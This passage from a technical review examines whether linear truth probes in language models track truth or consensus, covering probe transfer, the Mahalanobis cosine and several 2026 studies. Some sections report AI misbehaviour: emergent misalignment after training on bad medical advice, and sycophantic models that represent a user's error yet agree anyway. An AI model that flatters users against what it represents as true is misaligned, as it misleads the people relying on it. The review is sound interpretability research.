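A probe can also fail because the new statements are harder to separate along any direction. This was the problem with the altered wording that Haller and colleagues tested. They trained a separate probe for each version, so their results correspond to the diagonal of a transfer table, where the training and test statements are of the same kind. Using more than 2,000 probes across ten models and four datasets, they fitted lines to measure how quickly AUROC declines as perplexity rises.

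On simple true and false statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.64 for asking the model directly. With a small neural network as the probe, the slope was −0.47 on TruthfulQA and −1.76 on MMLU. Larger size didn't reduce the decline. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of the models compared, at −1.53, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B had a slope of only −0.07. Knowing the answers didn't reduce the decline either, since it was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly.

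Two exceptions show that perplexity isn't the whole explanation. Translating statements into French or Spanish barely changed perplexity but clearly reduced the AUROC. Negating them changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of a neural network probe retrained on the negated statements. The problem with negated statements therefore seems to lie in the trained probe, while translation makes truth harder to read from the model's activations.

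A statement can also be unfamiliar because the things it mentions don't exist. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studies how such statements affect a probe's boundary between true and not true. The study tested 16 models with sAwMIL, the probe described earlier that identifies which tokens matter. Some statements used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others were about well-known fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom.

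They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its verdicts on actual true statements changed:

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Well-known fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

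For word definitions, most of the changed verdicts were on true statements that the new probe no longer classified as true. This may be partly because the dataset has about 3,500 statements with invented words and only 2,500 true ones, so relabelling the invented-word statements more than doubled the "true" class. Class size can't be the whole explanation, because relabelling the roughly 2,400 fictional word definitions changed only 8.2% of verdicts.

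Dies and colleagues deliberately gave the second probe different labels, so this experiment doesn't test transfer. A probe trained on labels that treat Norminsk as a real city should change. The results do suggest that claims about unfamiliar things lie close to true and false statements in activation space, while well-known fiction lies further away. A small change in the training data could therefore change how a probe scores obscure claims, which include many discordant statements.

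### Comparing probes by their scores

Armstrong and colleagues' science direction worked on related subjects even though its cosine with the biology direction was low. One reason this can happen is that ordinary cosine similarity counts every coordinate equally, including those that hardly vary between statements and so barely affect the scores. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this:

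cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) × √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 0.01, and the probes are w₁ = (1, 10) and w₂ = (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate, which both probes weight equally.

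Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well each measure accounts for transfer. For every pair of datasets, they trained one probe on the first dataset and a reference probe on the second. They then compared the similarity of the two probes with the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. The table shows R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line explains:

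| Model and type of data | Mahalanobis | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 20 | 0.990 | 0.628 |
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 33 | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama 70B, truth, layer 50 | 0.963 | 0.422 |
| Llama 70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama 70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama 8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen 7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

For comparison, Azizian and colleagues got an R² of only 0.35 when they related ordinary cosine to the loss in AUROC.

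The near-straight line has a mathematical explanation. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If each class's scores follow a bell curve and the classes are the same size, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the reference probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to

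s/√(4 + s²).

Both formulas give S-shaped curves that flatten out at similar rates, so plotting the AUROC against the Mahalanobis cosine gives nearly a straight line. Near the middle, the AUROC is about 0.5 + 0.56 times the cosine. For s = 1, the exact AUROC is 0.76 and the exact cosine is 0.45, and the line gives an AUROC of 0.75. An AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.38.

The relationship weakens when the classes are very unequal in size or the reference probe separates them poorly. Using a mass-mean probe as the reference also weakens it, lowering R² to 0.79. A more basic limitation is that training the reference probe requires labels for the new kind of statement. Anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly, so the method explains transfer rather than predicting it.

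The choice of test statements matters especially when comparing a truth probe with a consensus probe. Suppose each probe reproduces its own labels perfectly, scoring statements +1 or −1. On the earlier set of 1,000 statements, where the two labels agree on 950, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. On a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of truth and consensus, their correlation is 0. A high Mahalanobis cosine on ordinary facts is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model represents truth and consensus separately.

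### When a failed transfer is evidence

A model can have a common truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of statement has an AUROC of 0.5 on another. Suppose the average difference between true and false statements is a for one kind and b for the other, and that a and b have equal lengths and are at right angles. With equal noise in every direction, a probe along either one is at chance on the other kind of statement, but a probe along a + b works on both.

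No measurement on these two kinds of statement can determine whether (a + b)/2 is a shared truth direction, which a second component hides in each kind of statement, or whether a and b are unrelated and the joint probe merely adds them up. These are two descriptions of the same vectors.

The published results fit this pattern. Ying and colleagues take the success of joint training as evidence for general directions, though they accept that these may be combinations of specific ones. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes, and they take this as evidence that the directions are orthogonal.

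Testing a probe on a kind of statement absent from its training data can show whether different kinds share a direction that separates true from false. Suppose that, for each kind, the average true and false activations are 6 apart and the noise in every direction has standard deviation 1. If the direction from false to true in each kind is unrelated to the others, a probe trained on ten kinds has an AUROC of 0.91 on each of them but only 0.5, or chance, on an eleventh. If the true-false differences instead share a component of length 3 and are otherwise unrelated, two probes trained on separate kinds have a cosine similarity of just 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.86 on each other's statements, but a probe trained on ten kinds reaches 0.97 on an eleventh.

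By this standard, there is good evidence that plain statements given to the model, rather than generated by it, share a direction. Probes for definitions, facts, logic and fiction work on one another's statements without joint training, and Liu and colleagues' probes did better on unseen tasks when trained on more types of task. The evidence is much weaker for lies, because Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on both kinds of lie. For the model's own answers, Azizian and colleagues' tests on left-out tasks support the sceptics, although they covered only seven tasks.

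A joint probe trained on medical misconceptions can do well on medical statements by adding a direction that only works for medicine. This is another reason to set aside whole kinds of statement, as in the nested validation described earlier.

### Testing the criteria for belief

Uniformity, one of the four standards for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein propose, requires a probe to transfer between subjects. A direction that reverses between subjects fails this standard, so an AUROC of 0.28 counts as a failure even though reversing the probe would give 0.72.

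Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Training on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence, which covers negations, combinations of statements and rephrasings, was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for attention heads particularly encouraging, and argue that these results support attributing beliefs to language models on some philosophical accounts.

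It is less clear whether models use truth directions that work across many subjects. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, which raised the log probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by an average of 0.05. Shifting them along a general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the direction that predicts truth across the most subjects may not be the one the model uses when it answers.

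A consensus direction could pass most of these tests, since on settled facts it would be both accurate and largely coherent. But majority opinion isn't always coherent. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A probe that tracks majority opinion should therefore score A and B each as believed but "A and B" as disbelieved, which a coherent truth probe can't do. This test only works with contested statements, because if 95% of people accept each of two statements, at least 90% accept both.

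## Whether truth and consensus have separate directions

A model could represent "true" and "widely accepted" along one direction or two. Sturgeon and colleagues have come closest to measuring this. They trained a second probe to distinguish false statements that a historical character would have accepted from false statements that the character would have rejected.

### A probe for past beliefs

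Although both groups are false today, Sturgeon and colleagues' probe separated them with 95.2% accuracy. Its cosine similarity with their truth probe was −0.003, well within the range for two random directions. The truth probe also gave the two groups similar average scores:

| Statements | Average truth score |
|---|---|
| True, and the character would have accepted them | +0.41 |
| False, and the character would have accepted them | −1.10 |
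| False, and the character would have rejected them | −0.97 |

These averages are more informative than the cosine because they show how the probe scores actual statements. True statements score about 1.45 higher than false ones. Falsehoods the character would have accepted score only 0.13 lower than other falsehoods. So this truth probe doesn't detect what people used to believe.

Noise in the directions is unlikely to have hidden a large overlap. If the two probes were as noisy as Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes, whose average cosine was 0.25, an underlying cosine of 0.3 would shrink to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The cosine between random directions with 8,192 coordinates rarely exceeds 0.02, so a cosine of 0.075 would still have been distinguishable from chance.

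The evidence from true statements is weaker. Truths that the character would have accepted scored 0.24 higher than truths the character would have rejected, such as germ theory. With only 15 characters, this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), but it was a sixth as large as the gap between true and false statements. The scores also come from layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, where the truth probe is unreliable on chat-formatted text.

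### What else could separate the two groups

A probe for sentence length would probably also have a cosine near zero with a truth probe. We can therefore conclude from the cosine that the second probe detects something different from the truth probe, but not that it detects belief. It may partly detect wording, because the two groups came from different generation prompts, and Sturgeon and colleagues don't report a text-only classifier to test this.

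They also don't report which layer the probe used or how they divided the statements into training and test sets. A random split would make the test too easy, because characters from the same period probably share many mistaken beliefs, so the same belief could appear in the training set for one character and in the test set for another.

Leaving out one character at a time would be better, and leaving out whole periods would be better still. We could train the probe on the ancient and medieval characters and test it on the Victorians. A probe that detects acceptance would have to work on claims about the luminiferous aether after training on claims about ancient medicine, while one that had learned the vocabulary of ancient errors would fail.

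### Present consensus is still tied to truth

Even with perfect wording and a strict split, the experiment couldn't separate truth from present-day consensus. The prompt for accepted falsehoods specifies statements that are "Objectively FALSE by modern scientific/historical consensus". This is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it means experts today accept the statements labelled true and reject those labelled false. This is also true of the statements about cities and other simple facts that Sturgeon and colleagues used to train the truth probe.

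The table shows how three ideal probes would score each kind of statement:

| Statements | Probe for truth | Probe for present consensus | Probe for past belief | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, accepted then and now | High | High | High | +0.41 |
| False, accepted only then | Low | Low | High | −1.10 |
| False, rejected then and now | Low | Low | Low | −0.97 |
| False, accepted only now | Low | High | Low | Not tested |

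The measured scores show that the probe does not track past belief, but they are equally consistent with it tracking truth or present consensus.

The cosine between the two probes also can't show whether truth and consensus have separate directions. Suppose a model represents truth, present consensus and past belief along three perpendicular directions of equal length, t, c and p. Among statements about cities, truth and present consensus always go together, so a mass-mean truth probe has the direction t + c. The two groups of falsehoods differ only in past belief, so the second probe has the direction p. The cosine between p and t + c is zero. It would also be zero if the model had no truth direction and the "truth" probe had the direction c.

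The experiment does show that a truth probe doesn't respond to every claim that many people once made. This matters because language models learn from many old books.

The existing data might also allow a test of present consensus, because some theories that experts have abandoned survive as popular beliefs. For example, a radio engineer in the 1930s might have accepted that each part of the tongue detects a different taste, and many people may still believe it. A survey could find out which of the 1,800 accepted falsehoods in the data most adults still believe, and we could then compare truth scores for surviving and abandoned beliefs on similar topics. If the surviving beliefs scored higher, the truth probe would probably be detecting some present consensus. The language model would not need any new training.

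### What playing a character changes

Sturgeon and colleagues built the dataset to find out whether a model that plays a character also represents the character's mistakes as true. They got models into character in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
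- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character, and then trains it on descriptions it wrote of itself in character

Truth scores fell with a system prompt for nearly all kinds of statement, including simple facts. They fell less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The difference between the two drops was 0.86 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and had the same sign for all 15 characters. The other three methods produced differences of 0.46 to 0.93.

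In Llama, much of this effect may come from the historical setting rather than the particular character. When the questions and answers came from a random mix of the other characters' lives, the difference at layer 30 was still 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right character and about 0.33 for neutral facts. In the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive difference.

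Falling less than other falsehoods is also not the same as looking true. The rescaled scores described earlier, with known falsehoods at 0 and known truths at 1, show how far the falsehoods moved. Sturgeon and colleagues also had each model assert a falsehood and then challenged it, and separately asked a question whose answer depended on that falsehood. As a comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from a narrow area starts giving harmful answers in other areas too. Here the training data was bad medical advice. For Llama, the results were:

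| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the falsehood | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the first column are not quite comparable. The Open Character Training figure is how much more the accepted falsehoods rose than the rejected ones, and the emergent misalignment figure covers only falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

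After ordinary fine-tuning, accepted falsehoods had an average score of 0.43, about halfway between known falsehoods and known truths. Fine-tuning had raised this average by only 0.05, so it started at about 0.38. Even without any role-play, then, the truth probe scored outdated theories well above wrong statements about simple facts. The model may be less certain about these theories, or the probe may partly respond to how plausible they sound.

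The behavioural test is weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because the challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A model that backs down may have represented the claim as false all along, or it may be deferring to the experts. Challenging the model with "Are you sure? Most people disagree" and with contrary evidence would help distinguish these explanations.

#### Emergent misalignment

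The misaligned Llama model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, but its truth scores rose by 0.29 for denials of atrocities and by 0.16 for conspiracy theories. They rose by just 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts. Training also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original. The rotation doesn't explain the rise, because the original probe's scores for atrocity denials rose even more, by 0.48.

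Atrocity denials don't help separate truth from consensus, because they are false and most people reject them. A higher score could mean that the model now represents them as truer or as more widely accepted. Popular misconceptions would have been a useful addition to the thirteen categories that Sturgeon and colleagues tested.

#### A small cosine can still matter

Sturgeon and colleagues worried that Open Character Training might have changed only how the model represents the topics of a period. To check, they took the activations and removed the direction that separates accepted from rejected falsehoods. After this, 61% of the difference in truth scores remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. They conclude that most of the change was along the truth direction.

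In Llama, 39% of the difference in truth scores disappeared, even though the removed direction had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.06 with the truth probe. If the probe stayed fixed, removing a direction reduces the difference in truth scores by the cosine multiplied by the difference along the removed direction. Losing 39% with a cosine of 0.05 therefore means that the groups differed about 0.39/0.05 ≈ 8 times as much along the removed direction as along the truth direction. Here again, the Mahalanobis cosine would be more informative than the ordinary one.

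### Agreeing with a user, a group or a population

A model can agree with the person it is talking to, with the other participants in a conversation, or with a whole population. If three people in a chat insist that Rome is the capital of Spain, a model that agrees with them sides with the majority in that chat but disagrees with nearly everyone outside it. Several studies from 2026 look inside models under pressure from one user or a group, and their results can be mistaken for evidence about consensus in a whole population.

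#### One user

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads in twelve models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by how much their output changed when a user's answer to a trivia question was wrong instead of right. Pandey then ranked the heads again using plain true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads in one ranking were also top heads in the other, whereas only about one head would overlap by chance.

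Setting the shared heads' output to zero made the small model Gemma-2-2B agree with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

The overlap between the rankings is less surprising because the trivia prompts also compare true and false claims, using one template and varying whether the user's answer is correct. This may explain why probes trained on these prompts transferred to plain statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, while Ying and colleagues' truth probes barely beat chance on sycophantic lies. In that test, the model agreed with the user in both the lies and the controls. The stable accuracy in Gemma also complicates Pandey's account, because it shows that the model can judge plain statements without the shared heads.

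Pandey's most relevant result for consensus comes from contested claims with no correct answer. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing with these claims involved many of the same heads as factual correctness, but the cosine between the two directions was below 0.14 in absolute value. So agreeing with an opinion seems different from judging a fact correct. To measure consensus, though, we would need to compare common opinions with rare ones, which could give a different direction.

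In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying how sceptical of established science the user sounded. On climate, Llama-3.1-8B used more language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, with the rate rising from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen2.5-7B showed a smaller increase, and Mistral-7B didn't change. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths, however, became slightly less assertive when the user was sceptical.

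Cheon also trained probes to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. They were 100% accurate in Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate in Mistral, and Cheon infers that Mistral holds its position because it largely fails to represent the scepticism. That inference is doubtful, since Mistral did respond after five rounds of increasing pressure. The probes are also trained to detect only the user's attitude, which the prompt states in words, so their output would be the same whether the user belonged to a tiny minority or agreed with most of the country.

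#### A group in the conversation

Agents that give in to a majority can still keep the information behind their first answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) showed this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model answers alone, then answers again after three scripted agents all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy, so any sign of "Spain" in the activations must come from the model's own processing.

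Ni and Zou looked for the country with the Jacobian lens, a method that converts an activation into a ranking of the words the model is ready to produce. For agents that had given in, they measured how often the original country was among the top 100 words, minus the same figure for an unrelated country. They repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it, so that it couldn't simply work backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain":

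| Model | Gave in | Original country, first answer visible | Original country, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The share that gave in refers to the version with the model's first answer visible. Hiding that answer raised the share from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B, so seeing its own earlier answer seems to have made that model much less likely to give in.

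In the first three models, agents that gave in to the majority represented the country behind the majority's answer as well as the one behind their own original answer. A model can therefore represent its own premise and the group's at the same time. It is less certain that the model uses its own premise, because strengthening the direction for the original country restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

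Ni and Zou call their result a represented premise rather than a belief, which seems right. Their method detects which country the model represents, so it doesn't show whether the model represents a claim as true or as popular. They first tried to read the agent's preferred answer directly, using multiple-choice questions, but failed. When a coordinator told the agent which letter to report, the letter of the agent's preferred answer ranked first in none of 1,000 cases at the layer they had chosen in advance.

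They also included only questions the model had first answered correctly. Most people who know the answer would say Madrid too, so the majority in the conversation disagrees with both the facts and the wider population. To separate the facts from popular opinion, the scripted agents would have to argue against a popular misconception the model had initially repeated, or for one it had initially rejected.

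#### Persuasion or pressure

When a group's claim changes a truth probe's score, the model may just have accepted new information. Schouten and colleagues tested how truth probes respond to earlier sentences. One of their prompts describes a picture as showing four children playing in water, then asks whether the children are wet. The probes' scores for the second claim generally depended on the first, as they should, but they also changed when the earlier sentence was irrelevant or consisted of random characters. Part of any change under social pressure could therefore come from the extra text in the prompt, so an equally long conversation about something else would be a good control.

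#### What a character in a story believes

Some evidence suggests that models can represent a belief separately from the facts. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang that used short stories whose main character may be mistaken about what has happened. Linear probes could accurately predict both whether a claim was true in the story and whether it was true from the character's point of view.

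This makes a separate representation of consensus more plausible, but tracking a character's beliefs is much easier than tracking a population's, because the story contains everything the model needs to work out what the character has seen. To represent whether most adults believe that bats are blind, the model has to combine scattered evidence from its training data, and it may do so only when a prompt asks what people think.

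### Other things a truth probe could be reading

Besides truth and consensus, a probe could detect which claims tend to appear together, whether the model is recalling something familiar, or which claims appeared as assertions in the model's training data. Each of these usually correlates with both truth and consensus.

#### Claims that appear together

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers an explanation for why a model would learn a truth direction. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model that distinguishes true text from false text can better predict the next claim. For example, "the Earth is flat" is a more likely continuation after a sentence saying that the Moon landing was a hoax.

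*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* tests this with tiny models trained on pairs of facts. In a share ρ of the examples both facts are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reading saves the model

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second fact. This is a full bit when half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% correct examples, a linear truth direction eventually appeared. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and true and false examples became linearly separable after about 7,500.

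An ordinary model, Llama-3-8B, also behaved as predicted. It assigned the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones.

In the tiny models, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. If most texts repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would represent the misconception as true. With real text, a model could still learn to tell a misconception from its less common correction if the misconception mostly appears alongside other errors and the correction mostly appears in otherwise accurate texts.

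How strongly errors cluster in real text is therefore important, but the paper's evidence on this is weak. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But in this labelling scheme, an event is "certainly false" if the article reports that it didn't happen. An accurate sentence such as "The dam did not burst" would count, so the figure is little help in judging whether false claims cluster.

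Training may favour correct answers for another reason. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that random errors are hard for a model to predict, while correct answers follow rules it can learn. When correct and random wrong answers were equally common in training, an 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer 59% of the time, while the smallest models did no better than chance. The paper notes that this effect would not filter out a coherent system of false claims. A popular misconception is much more like such a system than like random error, because people tend to repeat the same mistake.

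#### Familiar knowledge

Probes may instead mostly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the wrong answers of two models into two kinds. The answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago probably comes from a strong learned association between him and the city, while a birthplace given for someone the model has learned nothing about is closer to a guess.

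To sort the answers, they blocked attention from the tokens naming the person or thing in question and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. On 12,293 questions, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A separate linear probe for each kind of error, reading the last token, then had these AUROCs:

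| Model | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth. This is worrying for truth probes, as popular misconceptions are likely to resemble associated errors because both tend to link things that people mention together.

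The conclusion goes a bit too far, though. The errors were the models' own answers, so the models may represent some of them as true, as in the earlier Sydney example. The sorting method also guarantees some similarity between associated errors and correct answers, because it selects errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. And an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the probe detects more than recall. A better test would use misconceptions that a model rejects when asked directly, since it must then have some information that they are false.

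How a model judges such statements can change during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models could continue the pattern by judging either what is true or what sounds true, just as a probe trained on simple facts could track either one. During training, the models switched suddenly between the two, even though their performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable.

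Wen and colleagues measured answers rather than activations, and a claim can sound false without most people rejecting it. For example, few people have any view on whether a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Still, their result is a reason to repeat a probing experiment on several checkpoints of the same model, because a truth probe's accuracy on misconceptions may change from one checkpoint to the next.

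#### What the training data asserts

Fine-tuning a model on false documents can make its truth scores follow the documents' claims. In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents describing why people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and settings, but each presented a different main motive as an established finding: helping others, exploiting others, advancing one's own goals, or just getting the task done. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

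Kumar and colleagues measured the effect with a truth direction fitted on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary and their negations. They applied this direction unchanged to the four copies. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored as truer than the claims from the other three sets. The pattern held when they negated the claims.

At most one of the four motives can be people's main reason for using AI, so at least three of the copies gave their highest truth scores to a false claim. This isn't really a flaw in the probe, because a model learns about the world only through its training data, and a truth probe can at most detect what the model has learned to represent as true. But a high score doesn't establish that a claim is true, since repeating a falsehood in enough training documents can raise its score.

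The documents present their claims as the settled view, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe follows what the documents assert or what they suggest is generally accepted. The probe might also just be tracking how probable the text is. Fine-tuning makes the claims from a model's own documents more probable as text and probably makes their negations less probable, which could produce the same pattern.

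A variation on this method could test truth against consensus directly. We could invent facts about which the model has no prior information, such as the diet of a fictional beetle, and write four sets of documents:

| | Documents report that most people believe it | Documents report that most people don't |
|---|---|---|
| Documents present the claim as true | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| Documents present the claim as false | Set 3 | Set 4 |

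Sets 2 and 3 contain discordant claims. The experimenter controls both labels, so there is no need to run a survey or guess at Victorian opinion. We would fine-tune one copy of a model on each set, then apply truth and consensus probes fitted on the original model. If the truth probe measures truth, its scores for the invented claims should be higher for sets 1 and 2 than for sets 3 and 4, and what people believe should make no difference. If its scores are also higher for set 3 than for set 4, it is partly measuring consensus, because the documents in both sets present the claims as false.
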